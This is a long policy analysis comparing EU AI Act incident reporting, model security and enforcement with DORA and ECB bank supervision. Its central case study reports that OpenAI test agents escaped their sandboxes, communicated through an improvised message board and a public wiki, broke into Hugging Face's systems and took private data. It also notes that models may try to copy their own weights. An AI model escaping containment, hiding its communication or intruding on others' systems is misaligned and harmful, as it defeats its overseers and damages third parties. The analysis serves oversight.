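Banks and signatories of the Code of Practice must report serious incidents to the authorities. DORA, the EU law on technology risk in finance, usually gives a bank at most 24 hours to send its first report. The Code gives an AI provider two to 15 days, depending on the harm. DORA and the Code also set rules for keeping attackers out. The AI rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

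### Reporting deadlines

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets fixed deadlines for these reports. The EBA's *Joint Technical Standards on major incident reporting* first set out the deadlines for banks in draft, and Springlex (2025) reproduces the final regulation.

| | AI provider under the Code | Bank under DORA |
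|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the provider learns of its model's involvement | When the bank learns of the incident or classifies it as major |
| First report | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 4 hours after classification and 24 hours after learning of the incident |
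| Updates | At least every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident | Within 72 hours of the first report, and again when normal business resumes |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | Within one month of the last update |

If criminals use a model to shut down a power grid on 1 March and the provider first learns of the model's role on 20 March, it must report the incident by 22 March. The Code also requires the provider to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the news and social media, and to tell users and other companies how to report them.

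The provider's first report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and its role, and the provider's response. It must also include any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

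Banks have to send updates sooner if the situation changes significantly (ESMA, 2024). A bank that realises only after the first 24 hours that an incident is major has four hours from that point to report it. The European Commission wanted the first deadline to be as short as possible while leaving some flexibility for less time-critical services.

The Code's reporting deadlines for AI run only from when the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers therefore already have time to establish whether their model played a part in the harm, which usually happens at another company, so this need is a weak reason for giving them longer deadlines. Five days is also a long time to allow for reporting a cyberattack that is still spreading.

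### What counts as serious

EU rules define a bank's major incidents largely in numbers. The incident must affect a critical service. It must also either involve a malicious break-in that could lead to a loss of data, or cross at least two of several thresholds. These include:

- more than 100,000 affected clients, or more than 10% of those who use the service;
- more than two hours of downtime in a critical function;
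- effects in at least two member states;
- costs above €100,000.

Suppose a bank's payment app fails for three hours and 150,000 of its 2 million users cannot pay. The bank must report the failure because it exceeds the 100,000-client and two-hour thresholds, even though it affects only 7.5% of users.

The AI Act has no such numbers. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any harm in the table except a cybersecurity breach. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says many of the terms are vague or undefined. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the Code also does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

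The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", but the Act's definition of a serious incident has no such category, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code. A provider could therefore argue that it need not report a breach unless the breach also caused one of the harms listed in the Act. The AI Office should reject this argument because it would leave the five-day deadline with little purpose, but settling the point in writing would be better.

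Meta has not signed the Code, so its only reporting deadline is the Act's "without undue delay". The Code's deadlines bind xAI, which signed the safety chapter but not the other two, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Protecting the model

The Code's security duties are mainly meant to stop people from stealing a model or using it without permission. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. At a minimum, it must plan for an outside group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with their own hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

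The goal must also cover any other attackers the provider expects. For a leading developer, these should include foreign intelligence services, but the Code leaves the provider to decide. The €1 million figure looks low for a minimum. Training a systemic-risk model can cost tens of millions of euros, so a rival or a government could sensibly spend far more than €1 million to steal one.

Much of the detail concerns the model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The provider must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and receive an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. It must also restrict physical access to its data centres and check at least every six months which people and programs have permission to use the weights.

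It must also make the weights hard to extract through the software that runs the model, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 200 gigabytes. A thief who could send out one megabyte per second would need a little over two days to copy it. At ten kilobytes per second, the theft would take about 231 days, giving the security team much more time to notice.

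The Code's definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, infiltrators and AI models themselves. Providers must run background checks on people who could reach the weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering. They must also run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to prevent them from copying their own weights elsewhere.

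A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its Model Report. This flexibility is reasonable because security methods change quickly. The rule on independent review is weaker because the Code calls for regular external security reviews only if the provider's own expertise is inadequate, so a provider that considers its own team good enough can go without them.

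### How banks test their defences

In 2025 the ECB began overseeing threat-led penetration tests of significant institutions under DORA. In these tests, a bank hires specialists to attack its live systems using the methods of criminals or hostile states.

A small group at the bank plans the test and agrees its scope with the authority, without telling the staff who defend the systems. An outside company first studies who is likely to attack the bank and how. The testers then spend at least 12 weeks trying to reach systems behind critical functions such as payments. Afterwards they go through the attack with the defenders, and the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

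Banks that DORA requires to undergo threat-led penetration testing must normally do so at least every three years. Some financial firms may use their own staff as testers, but significant banks must hire external testers. The responsible authority confirms in writing that the test met the requirements, but this does not certify that the bank is secure.

The Code requires frequent attack tests "as appropriate" and rewards for outsiders who find flaws in a provider's public services. The provider decides what to test and how often, and can use its own employees as testers. An AI company that tests itself every month may find more flaws than a bank that hires outsiders every three years, but nobody outside the company has to check whether the tests were difficult enough.

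The AI Office could align the two regimes fairly easily here by asking each provider for a similar external test of its weight storage and model sandboxes, with the scope agreed in advance. The Office would not have to answer the much harder question of how much risk from a model is acceptable.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay in sandboxes. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

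- **Late May:** an internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that it should not have.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal software service. It repairs the service and resumes testing.
- **11–12 July:** agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread to more of its systems. They obtain limited private data during the intrusion.
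- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- **19 July:** a security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly discloses its part.

If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, to 25 July. OpenAI appears to have met the deadline. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. A bank that received the same alert on 19 July would have had to report it by 20 July.

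The eight days before the alert did not count toward OpenAI's reporting deadline. A company with poor monitoring learns about incidents later and so has a later deadline, which weakens its incentive to monitor well. Banks have the same incentive problem, but supervisors inspect their monitoring, and the penetration tests show whether staff notice an attack.

Anthropic models also entered three organisations' systems during security tests. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board and targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for flaws to exploit.

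Accounts of the wiki case conflict. When asked about it in September, another Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported that case. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Neither case clearly meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, so a missing report would not prove a violation, but it does suggest that providers and researchers disagree about what is worth reporting.

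### Did the Act cover a model in testing?

The duty to report was already in force during the intrusion, but the Commission could not enforce it until about three weeks later. It is less clear whether the duty covered the models.

Most of the damage came from agents running on an internal research model, which OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the Act's scope, and that the AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

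There are also good arguments that the Act covers some activity before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from developing a model, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Code's opening principles, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, also call for risk management during development, before a model goes on the market, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to something the Act excludes.

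Under the Act, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI had planned a test in a closed environment, and an accidental escape does not fit this exception well.

The exclusion also might not apply if OpenAI built the research model by continuing to train a released one, because the Commission would normally treat the two as the same model. OpenAI has said that the research model was comparable in scale to its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not show that they share an origin.

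The simplest argument for a duty to report the incident is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents running on it repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset. The exclusion for pre-release models gives OpenAI little protection here, because it had not built this model only for internal research. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, also conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

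If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it didn't have to report anything, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been much the same. This gap is serious because developers often test their most capable models long before release and with fewer safeguards. DORA has no similar gap because it covers a bank's computer systems whether or not the bank uses them for a product on sale.

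### How close are these rules to the banks'?

Of the EU's rules for systemic-risk AI models, those on incident reporting most resemble bank regulation. Under most of the Code, providers set their own limits and design their own tests, but they cannot choose their reporting deadlines. They must also report serious incidents to a public authority, even though companies would usually prefer to keep them quiet. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

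The resemblance is weaker when the AI Office has to check a report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warning in May and the security incident of 5 July. The ECB can examine any period at a bank and has long experience of doing so.

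Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the intrusion, which also shows why near misses matter. Under the Code, a near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A provider does not have to report near misses separately, but it must include them in a serious-incident report if they seem connected to the incident. It must also update its Model Report if a near miss undermines its reasons for considering a risk acceptable, though an unreleased model may not have a Model Report.

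If near misses had the same five-day reporting deadline as security breaches, and OpenAI had recognised the 5 July problem as a near miss, its report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The AI Office would probably not have stopped the tests overnight, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done, and might have connected it with what the other team saw in May.

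EU rules require little more near-miss reporting from banks than from developers of systemic-risk AI models. Banks may report significant cyber threats voluntarily, and must report a series of smaller incidents if these have the same apparent cause and together count as major. Aviation has a stronger rule. Pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers in the EU must report within 72 hours any event that posed a significant safety risk, even if nobody was hurt. A similar rule for AI would need a narrow definition, because models often attempt forbidden actions in tests. It could start with cases in which an agent leaves its sandbox or gains access that its developer did not intend.

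Companies may also hesitate to report if they expect a fine. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, compares this with data-protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

Financial firms also have better ways to learn from each other's incidents. DORA allows them to share information about cyber threats within trusted groups, and the European supervisory authorities must publish a yearly anonymised report on major incidents. The Code encourages providers to cooperate but does not require anyone to share the lessons of an incident report with other developers. OpenAI told the software's vendor about the flaws its agents had exploited, and published a full technical report on 26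 August, more than five weeks after it identified the cause. Other developers were testing similar agents in the meantime. The AI Office could send other developers a short warning within days of receiving a report, without naming the company or describing the flaws in enough detail to help an attacker.

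## Powers to inspect, correct and punish

The AI Office can do little with an incident report unless it can question the provider and get the problem fixed. The Act gives the Commission strong powers to do this, up to fining the provider and removing a model from the market. But the Act never requires a provider to get permission first, whereas banks need permission for several important steps.

### Permission before launch

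A bank needs a licence to open, the ECB's approval for its directors, and permission to use its own models to calculate capital requirements.

The ECB received 14 licence applications in 2025, mostly for new, smaller banks, and 110 notices from investors who wanted to acquire or enlarge a major stake in a bank. Applicants withdrew one licence application and three notices after negative assessments. National authorities began withdrawing the licences of two small banks, one insolvent and the other in serious breach of money-laundering rules.

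Significant institutions notified the ECB of 1,672 appointments to their boards and other senior posts. The ECB checks, for example, whether candidates have enough experience and time for the job and are free of conflicts of interest. It had at least one concern in about 41% of its assessments and attached 122 obligations to its decisions. In 30 cases, fewer than one in 50, the bank withdrew the candidate after the ECB signalled that it might refuse. The check also has an effect beyond these cases, because banks presumably avoid proposing people they expect the ECB to reject.

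Banks' requests also led to more than 90% of the 77 internal-model investigations the ECB launched in 2025, usually because a bank wanted to introduce or change a model. The ECB started only about 5% on its own initiative. At an average of 16 findings each, the 77 investigations would have produced about 1,200 findings, and a bank waiting for an answer has a good reason to correct its mistakes quickly.

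A provider of a systemic-risk model has notification and reporting duties, but it needs no approval to train the model, release it, or appoint the person in charge of its safety. A bank must get the ECB's approval before materially changing the model it uses to estimate mortgage losses, whereas an AI company can replace the model behind a chatbot with millions of users without asking the AI Office.

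Copying the banking system would have practical drawbacks. The ECB takes 113 days on average to assess a director, and an AI developer might release several models in that time. Users might also treat official approval as a guarantee that a model is safe. An alternative to a licence would be to require providers to submit the Model Report a few weeks before release, so that the AI Office could read it and object while the model was still easy to hold back.

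### From questions to corrective measures

The Commission usually begins using its formal powers by requesting information. According to its *Article 91* page, it can ask for the documents a provider must keep under the Act and anything else it needs to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

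If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office have access as deep as the provider's own employees have, and lets it require the provider to switch off logging of what the Commission's testers do.

Before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the dialogue concerns corrective measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to reduce a risk, for example by having outside specialists attack its sandboxes before it tests any new agent in them. The Commission can make this commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

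*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares commitments by AI model providers with those in EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the law. If an AI model provider breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. Commitments can quickly set a rule for one company, but only if the company offers them.

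Article 93 also lets the Commission request three kinds of corrective measure without an offer. According to the European Commission, it can request:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restrictions on the model's availability, its withdrawal or its recall.

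Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Articles 53 and 54 cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. The first item omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models, possibly because of a drafting mistake. The Commission therefore cannot use its simplest corrective power to enforce the duties that matter most. If a provider does not protect its model's weights adequately, for example, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, restrict or withdraw it, or rely on the threat of a fine for breaching Article 55.

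### Urgent measures

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

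Interim measures are the closest the EU comes to a veto over a release, but the Commission may not know enough about the model in time to use them, because a signatory can wait until the day of release to hand over the Model Report. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act also do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission exceeded its authority by creating such a strong power in a regulation meant to settle the details of its procedures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

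### Fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and for one with €200 million it amounts to 7.5% of turnover.

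The same maximum applies to every kind of violation in the article:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- failing to answer an information request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failing to take a corrective measure;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives those figures for Article 99(5), which covers incorrect information about AI systems given to national authorities and certification bodies. Christoph's figures may have come from that provision.

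The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including those in a code of practice. A provider is therefore unlikely to be fined 3% for answering a letter late.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The provider can ask for more time, and its response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, but its own staff see a version without confidential information. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

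CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, responded to the Commission's draft of these rules by asking for stronger rights of defence and better protection of the models (*Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements*, 2026). Three weeks is a short time to answer a case that could cost hundreds of millions of euros, but a possible extension and full review by the court make the deadline more reasonable.

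The Commission has more time. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends, and each formal step in its investigation, even an information request, restarts the five years. Suppose a breach ends in September 2026 and the Commission requests information about it in September 2029. The deadline then moves from September 2031 to September 2034. Further steps could extend it to September 2036, but no later unless a court case suspends the period.

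### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission prefers technical compliance dialogues, which are informal talks, unlike the structured dialogues in Articles 91 to 93. There is no public record of what the informal talks have changed.

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date, and its author, the lawyer Mätzler, founded a firm that represents providers. The Mondaq article gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, was already reporting on the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, also said that the Commission had first used its powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande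 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. In the first, the AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. The security questions covered threats from people, physical access and AI itself. In the second, the AI Office told more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data, and had not taken part in the informal talks, to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules.

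The letters' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a provider. According to the Mondaq article, the AI Office can send either a "simple" request, which the company may ignore, or a formal decision for certain AI systems. Article 91 makes no such distinction for providers of general-purpose models, who "shall supply the information requested", so ignoring the letter because of its title would be a considerable risk.

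In October it was unclear whether the AI Office had also opened a case on the agents that broke into other companies' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account, said the AI Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. But the topics Virkkunen listed at the time were security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same as in the August requests.

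On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, clearly about the incidents. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved, and what the companies had changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

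Virkkunen said all the companies had answered the earlier safety questions and the AI Office was analysing the answers. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but said the reports did not give a full picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She described information requests as the normal first step and said investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

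By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a corrective measure, binding commitment or fine for any provider of a general-purpose model. Its newest enforcement step concerned apps that use AI to create sexual images of people without their consent. An EU ban on such AI systems took effect on 2 December, and the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about the apps under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

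Uuk also reports that three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, have urged the EU in an open letter to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask for officials who can check those declarations.

Four months without a fine is not evidence of weak enforcement. Christoph notes that proceedings against large platforms under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in the first year. But by then the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, TikTok and others, and in his view platforms that had treated the law as a formality took it more seriously. While the AI Office is still establishing what happened, a fine would be premature but an evaluation would not, since one purpose of an evaluation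 is to find out what the answers leave unclear.

### How the ECB corrects banks

The ECB launched 163 on-site inspections of significant institutions in 2025, in addition to 77 model investigations. Forty of the inspections dealt with credit risk, 31 with internal governance and 22 with information technology. The 112 significant banking groups received an average of about two inspections or investigations each, although some received several and others none.

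Most of the severe findings in the technology inspections concerned IT and cybersecurity management, particularly how banks protect data and detect attacks. The AI Office is now sending developers letters asking about some of the same weaknesses.

An inspection usually leads to supervisory measures, which specify what the bank must do about each shortcoming. Some are binding and others are recommendations. The bank's supervisory team then checks whether the bank carries them out on time. Inspections and model investigations accounted for almost 63% of new measures in 2025, and 42.5% of all new measures were about credit risk.

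The ECB imposed only six financial penalties that year, for a total of €8,772,650. Five were fines for past breaches, totalling €8,585,000. Four of these were for breaking earlier ECB decisions on banks' credit-risk models, and the fifth was for incorrect market-risk figures. The remaining €187,650 was a periodic penalty, which builds up for as long as a bank fails to obey. The bank had missed the ECB's 2024 deadline for improving how it identified climate and environmental risks.

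Total penalties came to about 34 cents for every €1 million of assets at significant institutions. A higher Pillar 2 requirement can cost a bank much more. If the requirement rose by 0.1 percentage points, the hypothetical bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €600 million of capital. The bank keeps this money, but if shareholders' funds cost it five percentage points more a year than debt, the increase costs it €30 million a year, more than three times what the ECB collected in penalties from all banks in 2025.

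Judging by these figures, fines seem to be a small part of bank supervision, and most of the pressure seems to come from repeated findings, deadlines and requirements set for each bank. In at least five of the six cases, the bank had disobeyed an earlier ECB decision, which fits the explanation that the ECB normally corrects banks first and punishes those that do not comply. The ECB may instead be too lenient.

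The ECB must ask national authorities to deal with individuals and with most breaches of national law, so its own penalties are only part of the total. According to the ECB's *Annual Report on sanctioning activities in the SSM in 2025*, the ECB and national authorities together imposed 152 penalties in 2025, with fines of about €57.15 million. A national authority imposed the two largest fines, of €15 million each, on significant institutions at the ECB's request.

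Of the 219 proceedings that ended in a penalty, 139 were against individuals. The highest fine for an individual was €200,000, and authorities temporarily banned three people from certain roles at banks. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for providers, so a director who ignored a serious warning about a model would face no personal penalty under it.

### Acting without proof of a breach

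Proving that a company broke the law can take years, so it matters what a supervisor can do to one firm before then.

| Power | ECB, for a bank | Commission, for a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse permission | Licence, directors and internal models | None |
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the firm or product | On-site inspections | Model evaluations |
| Require improvements | After finding a shortcoming | After an evaluation raises serious concern |
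| Set a stricter requirement | Pillar 2 requirement | Commitments, if the provider offers them |
| Stop the business | Withdraw the licence, for example after insolvency | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The Commission has more power than its record so far suggests. Under Article 93, it can request the withdrawal of a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without first proving a breach. The provider would probably challenge such a decision in court, where the Commission would need strong evidence.

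The two authorities differ most in their ordinary powers. If ECB inspectors find that a bank monitors its computer systems badly, they can record the weakness, set a deadline, and come back to check. The ECB can also raise the bank's capital requirement if its overall risks justify it. If the AI Office is concerned that a developer monitors its AI agents badly, it can discuss the problem with the developer, which may then fix it or offer a commitment. The AI Office can require a change under its power to mitigate risks only after it has carried out an evaluation that raises serious concern.

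The AI Office's power to visit companies is also weak. According to the Mondaq article, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people about AI systems that it supervises directly, including those whose developer also made the underlying model. It could therefore probably visit OpenAI to investigate ChatGPT. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power to visit a company to investigate the model itself, although an evaluation can include access to the computers that host it.

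A possible fine of up to 3% of turnover gives providers a good reason to cooperate in informal talks, which may fix a problem faster than an official order. The Commission may therefore not need so many small powers. But banks also have good reasons to cooperate with the ECB, and it still records its findings and follows them up. The AI Office could start doing this without a change in the law. It could end each compliance dialogue with a written list of shortcomings and suggested deadlines, and publish each year how many the providers had corrected.

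## The AI Office, the ECB and supervisory colleges

An ECB proposal to raise a bank's capital requirement passes through a supervisory team and two boards that governments may not instruct. The AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, which also negotiates trade deals with the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. The Commission's trade role affects how freely the AI Office can act and how much help it can expect from the United States.

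### How the ECB reaches a decision

A Joint Supervisory Team supervises each significant institution from day to day. Its members come from the ECB and the national supervisors of the countries where the bank operates. Its leader is normally from a different country than the bank, which makes national favouritism less likely.

Suppose a team concludes that a bank has lent too much to one industry and that its Pillar 2 requirement should rise from 2.3% to 2.6%. The proposal goes through four steps:

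1. The team drafts a decision and gives its reasons.
2. The bank can read the file and comment on the draft, usually within two weeks.
3. The Supervisory Board votes on the draft.
4. The Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, has up to ten working days to object, or 48 hours in an emergency. If it does not object, the ECB has adopted the decision.

The rules for the last two steps come from the SSM Regulation of 2013. The Supervisory Board has a chair, a vice-chair, four other ECB representatives and one member for each participating country. With 21 countries, the board has 27 votes, and a majority is 14.

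The Governing Council can send back a draft from the Supervisory Board but cannot rewrite it, according to Banco de España's *How decisions are taken*. It must give its reasons in writing, and the Supervisory Board then submits a new draft. If national supervisors disagree about the objection, a mediation panel with one member per country can settle the matter, according to the ECB's *Decision-making* page. The procedure is indirect because the EU treaties give the Governing Council the final say at the ECB, and an ordinary regulation could not transfer that power to a new board.

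The ECB took 2,549 decisions on individual banks in 2025. The Governing Council adopted 1,154 of them, and ECB managers took the other 1,395 under delegated powers. Almost half of all decisions were about whether people were suitable for senior posts.

A bank can ask the Administrative Board of Review, a panel of five outside experts, to review an ECB decision, and can also go to the EU courts. The panel's opinions do not bind the ECB. Between 2014 and 2025 it completed 44 opinions, and in 12 it proposed withdrawing the decision or changing its content or reasoning. In 2025 it completed five and supported the ECB in all five. Banks may request few reviews because they accept most decisions or because they are reluctant to challenge an authority they deal with every week.

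### Independent but accountable

Members of the ECB's Supervisory Board may not seek or take instructions from EU institutions, governments or anyone else. The chair serves a single five-year term, so she does not need anyone's support for reappointment. EU governments can remove her only for serious misconduct or if she no longer meets the conditions for the job. The ECB must propose the removal and the European Parliament must approve it.

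One test of this independence came in March 2025, when the ECB allowed the Italian bank UniCredit to raise its stake in Germany's Commerzbank to just under 30%, although the German government opposed a takeover. National supervisors still hold 21 of the 27 votes on the Supervisory Board and may want to protect their own banks, but no country can block a decision alone.

The ECB also has to keep supervision separate from monetary policy. A central bank that worried about weak banks might keep interest rates too low, or it might be lenient with a bank that owed it money. The SSM Regulation therefore requires separate staff and reporting lines, and the Governing Council must hold separate meetings for the two tasks. Each side can obtain the other's confidential information only if it needs the information for its own work. In 2025, however, the ECB used an emergency rule to let the two sides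 exchange information temporarily because of geopolitical tensions.

The European Parliament must approve the appointment of the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, and the ECB must send Parliament a report every year. In 2025 the chair, Claudia Buch, attended three regular public hearings in Parliament, answered six written questions from its members, and twice met the euro area's finance ministers. National parliaments can also invite her to appear, but neither they, the European Parliament nor the finance ministers can tell her how to treat a particular bank.

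### The AI Office's place in the Commission

The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, explain that the Office belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and that the department's management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources. The Office prepares binding decisions but cannot issue them. The Act requires national AI authorities to have adequate money, staff and infrastructure, but has no equivalent rule for the AI Office.

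The AI Office must promote AI as well as police it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists helping businesses adopt AI and making Europe more competitive among the office's tasks. The ECB's supervisors have no similar duty to help banks grow. Promotion and supervision can support each other, since companies may be more willing to buy AI they trust. But an official who wants a developer to open a research centre in Europe may be reluctant to investigate it.

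Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. National authorities can ask it to use its powers, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* shows. Central enforcement avoids a problem the EU has had with data protection. The Irish authority took the lead on many large American companies because their European headquarters were in Ireland, and other authorities often found it too lenient.

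The 2026 Omnibus expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. The Act already gave the Office some power over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under the Omnibus, it alone supervises these systems, including when the provider and the model developer are separate companies in the same corporate group. It also alone supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, while the Spanish authorities supervise a Spanish company's chatbot built on the same OpenAI model.

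Exceptions cover AI in regulated products, some other high-risk systems, and systems used in areas such as law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance. The extra work could divert attention from systemic-risk models, because the public is likely to complain more about ordinary chatbots than about a badly designed virology test.

### The AI Board and the Scientific Panel

The AI Board has one representative from each EU country. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, but it has much less power than the ECB's Supervisory Board. The AI Office must tell the AI Board about enforcement measures and consult it before evaluating a model, but the AI Board does not vote on whether to fine a provider. Novelli and colleagues point out that it cannot settle disputes between national authorities, although the equivalent board for data protection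 can.

The country holding the EU's rotating presidency has so far chaired the Board's meetings. According to Uuk, the Board endorsed new rules in November 2026 under which it will elect a chair for two years. This should give it more continuity, though no new powers.

The Scientific Panel has 60 experts and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter tier. Under *Article 90, EU AI Act*, the alert must give the provider's contact point, the facts and the panel's reasons, and may include information the panel has gathered itself.

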